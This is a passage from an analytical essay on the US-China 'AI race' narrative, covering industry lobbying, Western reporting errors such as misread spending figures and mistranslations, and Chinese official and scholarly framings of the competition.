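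They also disagree about what China would do without American chips. Sacks thinks it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. China's attempt to build almost the whole chip industry at home can support either side. Phenomenal World (2025) judged that Biden's controls were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it, which supports Sacks's view. But if China is now determined to become self-sufficient whatever Washington does, American sales will help its AI companies in the meantime without making them dependent for long.

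Financial interests help explain who takes which side. Export controls reduce Nvidia's sales, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with the Chinese companies that want them. Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Sacks had invested in several AI companies. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. But business interests don't fully explain everyone's position. Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, argued at the same conference for spreading American technology, yet said that her company's most advanced chips "should be export controlled".

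Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also used the race to justify removing regulations and discouraging states from passing AI laws. But CERRE (2026), a European think tank, found that the plan also extended government influence over the whole AI industry, from chips to applications, "primarily in the name of winning the geopolitical race with China". In CERRE's view, this brought American policy closer to the Chinese model.

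### Lobbying against AI rules

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made AI companies test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their representatives, saying the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The following year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race. Its chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance "to surge ahead".

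When the Trump administration asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal. Some of the links were easy to see, such as a request for faster construction of data centres. A less obvious one concerned copyright. OpenAI was in a dispute with authors and publishers over its use of their work to train models, and it argued that loosening the copyright rules would help to beat China. Anthropic also raised fears about China in its submission, but it asked for strict chip controls and ways to test models for national security risks.

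The industry can lobby against rules without mentioning China. In May 2026, TechCentral.ie reported on research that identified 249 instances of large AI companies influencing regulation. The material studied included the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. One of the most common tactics was spreading stories about regulation, mainly that it "stifles innovation" and creates red tape. In Washington, the threat from China makes this older complaint more persuasive.

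In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections). It raised more than $100 million and promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the PAC's more immediate aim was to block state AI rules and punish the politicians who pushed for them.

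One such politician was Alex Bores, a New York State legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Leading the Future and its rival Public First, which supports AI regulation, together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. He lost in June, but said the money had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an Intercept investigation (Sledge, 2026), reports these figures, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises them.

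By late October only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money the AI and cryptocurrency committees spent in competitive races backed losing candidates. These totals are weak evidence of how voters responded to the AI race story, because they do not separate advertisements about China from other advertisements.

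### Do the promoters believe it?

Some critics infer from the companies' interests that they are dishonest. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accuses the government and the largest technology companies of "disingenuous rhetoric", which it says they use to persuade a sceptical public to accept data centres. The promoters' requests show that they have interests at stake, but that alone does not show that they are lying or wrong.

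They also have a serious case. The investor Marc Andreessen stated the fear behind it bluntly, writing that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Amodei argued that a China with powerful AI "could surpass us economically and militarily". Senator Ted Cruz said that whichever country wins, "the values of that nation will dominate AI". The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) makes a version of the case that doesn't depend on assumptions about AGI. It calls the race "America's to lose" and says the result will depend on "which power is able to innovate and drive global adoption fastest". It also warns that trying to slow China down would probably backfire.

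This argument does not depend on China's leaders aiming for AGI, or even seeing themselves as in a race. If AI greatly increases a country's wealth and military power, Americans have reason to care about falling behind a one-party state they distrust, whatever its plans. Critics' evidence that Beijing has other priorities is therefore a stronger reply to Aschenbrenner than to American Global Strategies.

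Some people accept this case without accepting the usual remedies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI, and also that AI could create new threats without safeguards. Navrina Singh, whose company Credo AI sells tools for AI governance, told the Axios conference that America would lose if customers could not trust its AI. The historian Niall Ferguson also thinks the superpowers are in a race, but in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) he is alarmed that neither it nor the race among companies is "in any meaningful sense regulated".

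Each promoter's sincerity has to be judged separately. The evidence of insincerity is strongest for Altman, who made a specific claim, used it to ask for billions of dollars and could not name a source. Even so, he may have believed a rumour. The State Council had published its real plan that year, and a garbled account of it could have sounded like a Manhattan Project. Zuckerberg's opinion of China changed along with his company's prospects there, which is suspicious, but many Americans with no financial stake also became more wary of China in those years.

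Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and, according to Transformer, manages more than $1.5 billion. Critics can fairly point out that he now profits if people believe him. He probably believed his forecast when he started the fund, since he was investing in it, but his financial stake is a reason to doubt that he would change his mind.

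In 2017 Amodei warned that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". Triolo notes that Amodei now wants to win that race, although the dangers he described are more pressing. He may have changed his mind because he started a company, or because AI advanced faster than expected and Chinese developers stayed close behind. He still warns about the dangers. The Internet Governance Project (2026) observes that many leading figures in AI policy want to believe both that AI is so dangerous that its development should slow and that America must beat China to it. A person can sincerely hold both beliefs, but they make it hard to know what to do. When Anthropic issued another warning in September 2026, Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) advised readers to take it seriously, but not to let it become "cover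 for entrenching US labs".

It is also unclear how much Silicon Valley had to persuade Washington of the story. He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, find that state actors and policy commentators also drive it. Politicians of both parties have adopted it. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days of R1's release, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Democrat Maria Cantwell wanted to win against China as much as Cruz did. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If that is right, companies were partly telling officials what they already wanted to hear.

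Critics of the race story have funders too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation also funded CSET and RAND, which Transformer lists among the organisations that shaped Biden's chip policy, and it once gave OpenAI $30 million. It has therefore funded both research that supported the race policy and journalism that attacks the race story. Transformer says it is editorially independent, and its article criticising its funder's other grants is some evidence of that.

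Hashim, Transformer's editor, wrote the critical history with three others, but he supports some of what the promoters asked for. In *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, published in July 2026, he argued that Washington should enforce its chip controls properly and keep trying to slow Chinese AI development. He wants the United States to extend its lead and then use the time to reach an agreement with Beijing.

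## How Western reporting turns competition into a contest, and the errors that follow

Journalists can spread the race story without sharing the interests of the people who promote it. A contest between two opponents fits easily into a headline and quickly shows readers why a new model or chip matters. Some of the reporting habits that come with the race story are harmless shorthand, but others have led journalists to publish false or unsupported claims.

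### "China" as a single competitor

A Fortune headline from December 2024, *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024), presents America and China as two players in a contest. It doesn't specify whether "China" means the Communist Party, the Chinese army or the Chinese companies that compete with Altman's OpenAI.

Chinese founders, officials and researchers disagree about AI. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race*, from May 2025, describes several of their disputes. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, thought AGI might be only two years away, and his success won him a meeting with the prime minister. Days later a vice-premier announced that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition". Tang Jie of Tsinghua University wanted Chinese developers to follow American innovations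 quickly and turn them into cheaper products. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state laboratory, said that anyone on the American path would "always remain followers". Few American reporters would attribute a single AI strategy to America, because Dario Amodei and the White House disagree about what winning means.

The shorthand "China" is fair in a sentence about censorship or import bans, because the Party can give orders to Chinese companies that no American president could give to Google. In a sentence about spending, it will mislead many readers into assuming that the money comes from the government.

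### One score and one finish line

In a 2025 article in The Week, *Is China winning the AI race?*, Joel Mathis called the competition "the space race of the 21st century" and wrote that some "crucial signs" pointed to America faltering. He quoted a writer in The Diplomat who said China accounts for "over 70% of global AI patent filings".

A patent filing is a request for legal protection, and it does not show that an examiner approved the invention, that it works or that anybody uses it. Chinese local governments spent years rewarding companies and universities for filing patents, while American laboratories keep many of their methods secret. The best models in 2025 were American, so China's share of filings evidently did not show which country led in models. Counts of research papers have a similar weakness. A paper that nobody reads adds as much to the American total as the 2017 paper in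 which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models.

The leader changes with the measure used. The Economist cites an IMF study in which AI adds 5.6 percent to the American economy over ten years and 3.5 percent to China's, mainly because China has a smaller service sector. Even estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models vary by source. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at two to three months in 2026, while the usual Western estimate in September of that year was about six months.

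Reporters have also declared China the likely winner on thin evidence. In the student dissertation *A(rtificial) I(mages)*, Martin examined 29 New York Times articles published before February 2019 and found that they presented China as winning an AI race. Yet in 2018 the researcher Jeffrey Ding had compared China's AI capabilities with those of the United States and found China behind on every measure except access to data. Martin selected the articles for their relevance, so they cannot show how often the newspaper presented China as winning.

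Researchers have studied a similar habit in election news for decades. "Horse-race" coverage focuses on who is ahead in the polls and neglects what the candidates would do. In *Jockeying for attention* (Reynolds Journalism Institute, October 2024), Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl report that such coverage can increase distrust of politicians and the press, and that it often exaggerates the leader's strengths and the other candidates' weaknesses. They see the same tendency in the Wall Street Journal article "How Apple Fell Behind in the AI Arms Race". They advise AI reporters to follow the rule "Not the odds, but the stakes", which they take from the journalism professor Jay Rosen.

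Roth and Voitl did not test whether AI coverage has these effects on readers. The comparison with election coverage may also understate the problem with AI coverage. An election has a date, a count and a winner, so a horse-race story describes the event's structure correctly even if it leaves out the policies. Nobody has set a date or a rule for winning at AI. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, whom Roth and Voitl quote, adds that horses run on tracks, "where progress happens in straight lines", but AI does not progress that way.

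A reporter can accurately describe two countries' different goals and still treat them as competitors in a single race. The standfirst of *How China Caught Up on AI—and May Now Win the Future* (Campbell, 2026) contrasts an America that "chases breakthroughs" with a China that is betting on "real-world adoption", then concludes that China's bet "may prove decisive in the AI race". But if the two countries want different things, both could succeed.

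### Cold War comparisons

In March 2024, Fortune asked whether creating AGI was like developing the atomic bomb. The article recalled that Soviet spies had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and it suggested that the United States might now be in "a new arms race, this time with China". It relied mainly on the investor Marc Andreessen, who thought American AI laboratories had very poor security.

Andreessen's point about security doesn't depend on comparing AI to the atomic bomb, because companies should protect valuable software from spies whether or not it can win a war. The comparison adds the ideas that AI is a weapon and that the first country to get it will dominate the others.

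In *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?*, Ding told Klotz that because AI is strategically important, it is "easy to plug it into the old narrative" of competition with the Soviet Union. But he called the analogy flawed, partly because AI is a general-purpose technology. Unlike a warhead, which has one use, the same language model can help a hospital, a bank and an army, so counting a rival's models reveals much less about its intentions than counting its missiles did.

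The history of the Cold War also supports the race story less than people who invoke it seem to think. Asia Society points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones build superintelligence. However, a superintelligence might act much faster than a nuclear arsenal could grow, so four years of monopoly could matter more this time. McInerney cites Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, who argue that American officials' false belief that they were behind, first the Nazis and then the Soviets, drove much of the American nuclear build-up. Reporters who compare AI with the Cold War rarely mention this.

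### Figures from interested parties

On 18 July 2023, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI testified to a House subcommittee about military AI. Time reported that Wang "noted" that China was spending three times more than the United States on developing AI tools, a verb that presents the figure as fact. The article described his company's Pentagon contracts in some detail but did not examine the number. Fox News, however, compared government spending, reporting that the Chinese government was spending three times as much as the US government. Wang himself attributed the spending to China's government in a written statement to a Senate forum.

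Wang's source was *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a short article by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. It summarised a forecast by the American market research firm IDC that spending in China's AI industry would reach $14.75 billion that year. That figure was for the whole market, including what private companies would spend on software, hardware and services, and was not a government budget.

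A month earlier, IDC's *Worldwide Spending on AI-Centric Systems Forecast to Reach $154 Billion in 2023* (2023) had given the United States more than half of the world total, or at least $77 billion, and ranked China third, behind Western Europe. The two forecasts are consistent, since $14.75 billion is just under 10 percent of $154 billion. On a like-for-like comparison, the United States was spending over five times as much as China. One third of $14.75 billion is about $5 billion, far too little to be all American spending, so Wang presumably compared the entire Chinese market with the US government's budget alone.

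Wang's second comparison was less wrong. Defense One (2023) quoted him as saying that the Chinese armed forces put "between one to two percent" of their budget into AI, and the Pentagon between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. He based this on *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 CSET study of thousands of Chinese military purchasing records. But the Pentagon's budget was about four times China's official one, so if China spent ten times the share on AI, it spent about two and a half times as much money.

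Even that may be too much, because CSET said it could "only estimate a floor" for Chinese military spending on AI, probably above $1.6 billion a year. It also found that AI was a small fraction of what the Chinese military was buying. News outlets drew different conclusions from the study. The Record's *China's PLA has made 'extraordinary progress' in procuring AI for combat* reported that the two armed forces seemed to spend about the same on AI. The headline in Hong Kong's South China Morning Post was *Chinese military may have an edge over US on artificial intelligence research*, although the article acknowledged that secrecy made the sums hard to calculate. Readers could conclude from coverage of the same records that China was level, that it might be ahead, or that it was spending ten times as much "proportionally".

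In 2018 an American general said that the Chinese government would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020. The number circulated widely and fed fears that the United States was losing, but MIT Technology Review reported in 2019 that its origin was "something of a mystery". CSET then estimated that China's public spending on AI research in 2018 was a few billion dollars, similar to what the US government planned to spend in 2020, according to South China Morning Post's *China may be spending far less on AI research than previously thought*. The estimate was preliminary, but CSET was confident that the real amount was far below $70 billion.

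| Figure for Chinese AI spending | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $70 billion by 2020 | Government spending | A general's speech, original source unknown |
| A few billion dollars in 2018 | Public research and development | CSET, from budgets and funding calls |
| More than $1.6 billion a year | Military purchases | CSET, from 2020 contracts |
| $14.75 billion in 2023 | The whole AI market | IDC forecast, reported by CGTN |

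Altman made his 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in private, so reporters could not check it at the time. In 2019, Frederick Kempe, head of the Atlantic Council think tank, made a similar comparison in print, writing that Xi had declared "a sort of space race or Manhattan Project around AI" (quoted in McInerney). Kempe may have been describing the 2017 plan, which any reader could have consulted.

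When Altman's claim became public in 2026, some reports carelessly overstated the case against him. Kanchwala wrote that Altman had "reportedly attempted to deceive" the government, but the agencies' failure to find the project he described does not prove that he tried to.

### Lost in translation

The 2017 plan's best-known goal is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 by 2030. Chinese has no words for "a" and "the", and 主要 can mean "main" or "major", so translators can choose between "the world's main AI innovation centre" and "a major AI innovation centre of the world". English readers will probably find the first more alarming.

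Some reports paraphrase the goal in ways that move further from the plan's text. Reporting on Wang's hearing, MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, wrote that witnesses had cited the Party's and the military's determination to be the world leader in AI by 2030, "posing a threat to U.S. national security". The plan does aim for leadership, and Martin quotes its ambitions for "leapfrog development" and for stronger "military and civilian intelligence technology", so it is not harmless. But Martin also notes that its main subject is the economy, and leading in a technology is not the same as dominating other countries. Transformer notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, by contrast, opens by saying that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI.

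The term for AGI causes similar trouble. The Economist explains that 通用人工智能 usually refers to AI with many practical uses, not the superhuman or self-improving system Americans often have in mind. Always translating it as "AGI" could make a local official's plan for factory software look like a bid for superintelligence. But Liang and some other Chinese developers do mean roughly what Altman means, so always using "general-purpose AI" would also be a mistake, and a good reporter has to ask what the speaker intends to build.

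An American official's account of Chinese views can more easily go unchallenged because few English readers can check it. In *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024), the anonymous ChinaTalk contributor Bit Wise observed that several Chinese outlets quickly translate and analyse interviews with people like Altman, while English-speaking audiences "seldom engage" with what Chinese intellectuals say about governing AI.

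### Old images of a Chinese threat

In an article in the journal *Big Data & Society*, Kerry McInerney argues that American talk of an AI arms race revives the "yellow peril", an old Western fear of invasion or domination by people from Asia. She calls the new version "Yellow Techno-Peril".

McInerney finds that commentators often describe the rivalry as a clash of civilisations, which leaves little room for compromise. Craig Smith, a journalist who worked with the National Security Commission on AI, traced China's supposed advantage to Confucius and wrote that Chinese citizens accept limits on their liberties "with a docility that surprises Western observers". In July 2023 an American general, Richard Moore, suggested that the US military would use AI more ethically because "our society is a Judeo-Christian society".

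Second, she compares the coverage with American alarm about Japan in the 1980s. Writers at that time also portrayed an Asian country as technologically formidable and somehow less human. Japan was a democracy and an American ally, so hostility to communism or fear of a military enemy can't explain that alarm.

Third, she argues that the rhetoric treats Chinese people, including Chinese Americans, as extensions of the Chinese state. She recalls the murder of Vincent Chin, a Chinese American whom two car workers beat to death in Detroit in 1982 while blaming him for job losses to Japan. She also discusses the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that began in 2018. According to an investigation she cites, 88 percent of the people charged under it were of Chinese heritage.

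McInerney collected her material in 2022 and 2023, while working on the AI Now Institute's timeline of arms-race rhetoric. She set up daily Google alerts for terms such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", skimmed the headlines, picked out relevant articles and analysed their language. This is a reasonable way to find examples and describe what they have in common. It cannot show whether their language is typical, because a search for "AI arms race" will mostly return articles that use the phrase, and she did not count how many contained racial imagery or compare them with coverage of, say, European AI.

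Much of it also comes from generals, politicians, executives and think-tank writers whom the press quoted or published, with a smaller part from reporters' own prose. The study also does not show that AI coverage led to the China Initiative, which grew out of older worries about espionage and trade. The evidence is strongest for the civilisational language, which is plain in the quotations.

McInerney describes the Chinese government's abuses against Uyghurs in Xinjiang as extensive and well documented, and she does not ask journalists to avoid criticising China. She advises them to explain such policies by their political and economic causes instead of by culture, and to distinguish the government from Chinese people.

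More examples appeared after DeepSeek released R1. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quoted Palantir's chief technology officer telling Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China". She wrote that many commentators had also come to see the race as a battle for human progress that the Chinese had to lose. Her article is an opinion piece and shows only that the theme McInerney described was still in use.

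### Reporting that questions the race

Some prominent Western publications have challenged the race story. Despite its headline, The Economist reported in May 2025 that China was preparing for "a different kind of strategic race", centred on practical uses of AI. (The headline comes from an Australian site's reprint and may not be The Economist's own.) Later that year, Chin and Huang wrote in the Wall Street Journal that "China is running a different race", noting that Xi had recently said little about AGI and was pushing companies towards cheap, useful products.

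Others reject the metaphor altogether. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, September 2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called the race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), by the former Pentagon official Colin Kahl, rejects the idea of "a single finish line and a single victor" and argues that the two countries are not converging on the same path. *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in May, argues that the race is not worth running. The same month, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat mentioned who was winning the race, then asked Kyle Chan "whether it even makes sense" to talk about the two countries in those terms.

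The headline of a June 2026 WIRED article, *I Met With China’s Top AI Experts. They’re Freaking Out, Too*, presents AI as a problem the two countries share. The article opens at a Beijing conference with sessions on humanoid robots and on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models repeatedly improve their own code. Readers who know China only from coverage that ranks the two countries might not expect Chinese experts to be worried about AI too.

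These articles show that American and British readers can find the criticism without searching obscure sources. But most are essays and long features, which people who see only daily headlines are less likely to come across. The phrase "a different race" also still presents the competition as a contest.

Defenders of the frame can reply that the competition is real, and that a newspaper would still have to report it without using the word "race". Two CSET researchers, responding to a group of articles about China's practical approach to AI, agreed that American companies concentrate too much on large language models. But they pointed out that the Chinese government also funds work on AGI, by more than one route, and said that China "pursues both projects simultaneously". The consultancy Rhodium Group describes a "snowball effect", in which American technology controls and Chinese retaliation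 make each other more severe.

Some people who believe in the race also object to how it is measured. A writer in American Affairs complains that Americans grade the contest "against our own preferred rubric" and so underestimate China, which has often won markets by selling adequate products very cheaply. If that is right, some of the errors understate the Chinese threat. A ranking of the most capable models may not show the competition that matters more to manufacturers.

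The other defence, that headlines have to simplify, is true and excuses much of what they leave out. It is a weaker excuse for adding race language, which often makes them longer. "How China Caught Up on AI" is shorter without "and May Now Win the Future", and "U.S. Models Have the Edge" does not need "In A.I. Race". Limited space also did not require Time to write that Wang had "noted" China's spending, since "claimed" is only two letters longer.

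## How Chinese official media and scholars describe the competition

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech about cooperation. He said AI development should be a symphony, not "a solo performance by a single country" (某个国家的独奏). In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he called AI the product of humanity's collective wisdom and China a provider of "international public goods", which benefit every country. He did not speak of a race, and he mentioned the United States only once, as the place where young scholars proposed the idea of AI 70 years earlier.

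### The official story

Three days earlier, *People's Daily* had published a commentary signed Huan Yu Ping (2026), a pen name. It contrasted "oil thinking" (石油思维), which treats data and computing power as scarce resources to hoard, with "water-flow thinking" (水流思维), which treats AI as a public good that should reach everyone. The commentary did not attribute oil thinking to any country, but Wang Yuanfeng, a columnist for Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of *Global Times*, wrote that Americans see AI data as the "new oil" and that China sees it as water.

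Official writers tend to be blunter the further they are from the top leadership. Xi asked all countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" (泛化国家安全概念), without saying who was doing it. Huan Yu Ping blamed "certain countries" for turning AI governance into a tool for protecting their own advantage. Global Times' *‘Nuclear energy’ or ‘nuclear weapons’?* (2026), an editorial published five days after Xi's speech, named Washington throughout. It took its central comparison from a New York Times commentary, which said that Americans see advanced AI as something like nuclear weapons, while the Chinese see it as something like nuclear energy.

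Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, was blunter still. After Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called China the "supervillain" of global AI, the newspaper's *Who Is Real 'Supervillain' in Global AI?* (2026) replied that some American politicians had made AI "deeply politicized". A month later, Tang's *Forcing Others to Pick Sides in AI Gains No Support* (2026) described American pressure on other countries to choose between technological systems as "typical tech hegemonism". Such commentary criticizes the United States directly, which lets Xi sound conciliatory before a summit.

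The tone can also vary within one organisation. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, *People's Daily* called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*). By 25 June, People's Daily Online (2026) was accusing American institutions, companies and politicians of trying to "smear" China's AI industry.

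Chinese outlets present American sanctions as a hardship that made China stronger. In the *Global Times* article *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, Chen and Gu (2026) wrote that the chip industry had suffered "external shocks" and then "blazed a new path" through self-reliance. The computer scientist Yang Jianlei made a more cautious, general claim in a Party journal, that outside pressure can often stimulate innovation (外部压力往往能够激发创新动力). *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with Cai Cuihong of Fudan University on the news site Guancha, gives a longer version in its introduction, describing nearly ten years of growing American pressure, starting with restrictions on Huawei, and an American mood now close to "panic".

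Official writers describe open-weight models, which they usually call open source, as a way to help poorer countries. Huan Yu Ping noted that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity, and credited Chinese open-source technology and knowledge sharing with helping developing countries catch up. The *Global Times* editorial said Chinese developers had released Moonshot AI's powerful Kimi K3 model because technology gains its power from "being used and improved by more people". Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries.

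This account fits Entman's description of a frame as well as the American race story does. In it, the problem is that a few countries may keep AI for themselves, and the cause is Washington's zero-sum thinking. The moral judgement contrasts hegemony with responsibility, and the remedy is an open, UN-centred system in which China plays a large part.

### Different words for different readers

Nine days before the Shanghai conference, Xi spoke to scientists in Beijing. According to the text in Hubei Daily (2026), he said that technological strength was increasingly becoming a country's "core competitiveness" (核心竞争力), and that "the situation spurs us on, and it also presses in on us" (形势催人，也逼人). He wanted China to have more say over international rules. In a decision about science prizes printed on the same page, the Party and government called on researchers to "seize the commanding heights"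 of science and technology (抢占科技发展制高点), a metaphor taken from the military positions that let an army dominate a battlefield.

Two commentaries from that July contrast even more sharply. A day after *People's Daily* praised water-flow thinking, Qiushi's *Win the Tough Battle to Build a Science and Technology Power* (2026) described an "intense and complex contest among major powers" (大国博弈激烈复杂). Its commentator warned that without breakthroughs, China would "remain subject to others' control over the long term".

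In September Zhou Li described AI in terms familiar to American promoters of the race. Zhou (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance"), says that the major countries all see AI as a way to seize the commanding heights of the future and are in "fierce competition" (激烈竞逐). In one of the first headings, Zhou says that the "model race" (模型竞赛) is escalating. Zhou then compares models by their leaderboard positions. Kimi K3 came fourth out of 189 models in one ranking, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and first in a test of writing code for websites.

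Zhou also calls AI a "new battlefield" (全新战场) for great powers, and argues that whoever holds the initiative in AI will gain the early advantage in international competition. Zhou describes all the powers as competing, but attributes American policy to a wish to preserve hegemony and Chinese policy to a wish to spread AI's benefits through openness.

*Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), a signed essay published in English by Beijing Review, argues that calling the rivalry a race "can obscure as much as it reveals", because researchers, chips and software cross borders. Its author, the sociologist Edemilson Paraná, also notes that American companies invoke the race when they want data centres and light regulation. The essay is fairer than most of what official outlets write themselves. Paraná accepts that the rivalry is real and describes a security dilemma in which Chinese advances alarm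 Washington and American restrictions alarm Beijing.

Chinese outlets also publish conciliatory messages in Chinese and competitive ones in English. *People's Daily* printed its commentary on flowing water in Chinese, for domestic readers. The Huanqiu page that carried Wang Yuanfeng's column also included a call for both countries to drop language that plays up competition (渲染竞争). *Xi urges sound AI advancement* (Cao, 2025), on *China Daily*'s front page for 28 April 2025, told foreign readers that China wanted a "first-mover advantage" and a "competitive edge".

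How an article describes the competition seems to depend about as much on its subject as on its language. Officials stress sharing when they write about diplomacy and global rules, and competition when they write about research and industry. Both messages can appear in one speech. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi told the session in April 2025 what China must do to gain an advantage in AI, then said AI could be an "international public good". A foreigner who reads mainly about summits and conferences will still get a gentler impression of the competition than a Chinese engineer does.

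Translation sometimes softens the message further. In its recommendations for the current five-year plan, the Party tells the country to seize the commanding heights of industrial AI (抢占人工智能产业应用制高点). China Daily (2025) translated this as striving to "gain the edge", and Capital FM (2025), a Kenyan news site, carried the same sentence. But an English report of remarks by the science minister, Yin Hejun, published by the Digital China Summit (2025), kept "seize the commanding heights", alongside a promise that AI would become a "global public good".

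American translators can err in the other direction. *Guiyang Evening News* (2025) printed the Chinese text of Xi's Politburo remarks, which includes the phrase 占领先机、赢得优势. CSET's translation of the Xinhua report renders 赢得优势 as "win superiority". 优势 usually means "advantage", so *China Daily*'s "competitive edge" is arguably closer, although it is also the version Beijing would prefer foreigners to read.

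Some Chinese official commentary appears abroad as paid press releases. The Australian news agency AAP carried Global Times' *Facing the questions of the AI era* (2026), a commentary on Xi's speech, on its website as a PR Newswire press release. Paid press releases also help spread the American story of an AI race.

Chinese outlets do not always reject the word "race", either. Like Western newspapers, official outlets find a race more newsworthy when their own side is doing well. A September headline in *Global Times* blamed a "US AI race mind-set" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). But Huanqiu's *美媒:中国正如何赢得全球人工智能竞赛* ("American Media: How China Is Winning the Global AI Race") did not object to the metaphor when it summarised a *Foreign Policy* article by Agathe Demarais of the European Council on Foreign Relations, who argued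 that China's cheap open models would win it the race.

### Scholars who reject the race

In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues against the race narrative on the grounds that AI development is international. Supply chains, researchers and open-source projects cross borders, so a government that treats every foreign gain as a loss may damage the system its own companies rely on. This argument does not depend on China being kinder than the United States.

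Xiao is right about the connections between the two countries, but countries can depend on each other and still be rivals. American export controls work only because Chinese developers need foreign chips, and Beijing has responded by trying to reduce that need. Xiao's argument shows that racing harms both sides, but they could still be racing.

Xiao's next objection is that the race story makes AI less safe. If the aim is to win, speed comes first, companies and governments share less information, and nobody wants to slow down to examine a risk. Each side also reads the other's precautions as hostile moves. Xiao connects this to the danger that a malfunctioning AI system may look like a deliberate attack. These systems act fast, so officials would have little time to find out what happened, and those who already expect an attack are more likely to believe they are seeing one.

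This last argument is the hardest to dismiss, because it gets stronger if the two governments are bitter rivals. It leads Xiao, who doubts that the two countries could agree on a grand treaty, to propose more modest steps: exchanges on how to test AI for safety, exercises that simulate accidents, work on shared terms, and a way to communicate during an incident. Xiao's model is the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which shows that enemies can manage a shared danger, whereas American promoters of the race cite the Cold War to explain why their country must win.

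Xiao's colleagues have tried some of this. Since October 2019, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security, and each has published three reports on terminology. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* ("AI Development, Application and Governance in China and the US"; Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects essays that grew out of the dialogues. In it, Lu Chuanying compares the two countries' paths to AGI, and Qi Haotian writes on military AI under a title that combines the Chinese words for competition and cooperation (竞合). CISS also published the collection in English as *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), which is some evidence that Chinese scholars don't save all their talk of rivalry for domestic readers.

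Sun Chenghao, another contributor, also does not describe the rivalry as an American invention. *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) cites the two governments' first official AI dialogue, held in Geneva in May 2024, as evidence that they can still cooperate.

Other scholars stay closer to the official position. Jiang (2026), in *解读完善全球人工智能治理体系的重要路径* ("Interpreting an Important Path for Improving Global AI Governance"), argues that AI should be a public resource, not a tool for competition and monopoly by a few countries. This may well be Jiang's own opinion, but it is nearly what Xi had said two weeks earlier, so we learn less from it than from Xiao's analysis.

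### What guidance and censorship do

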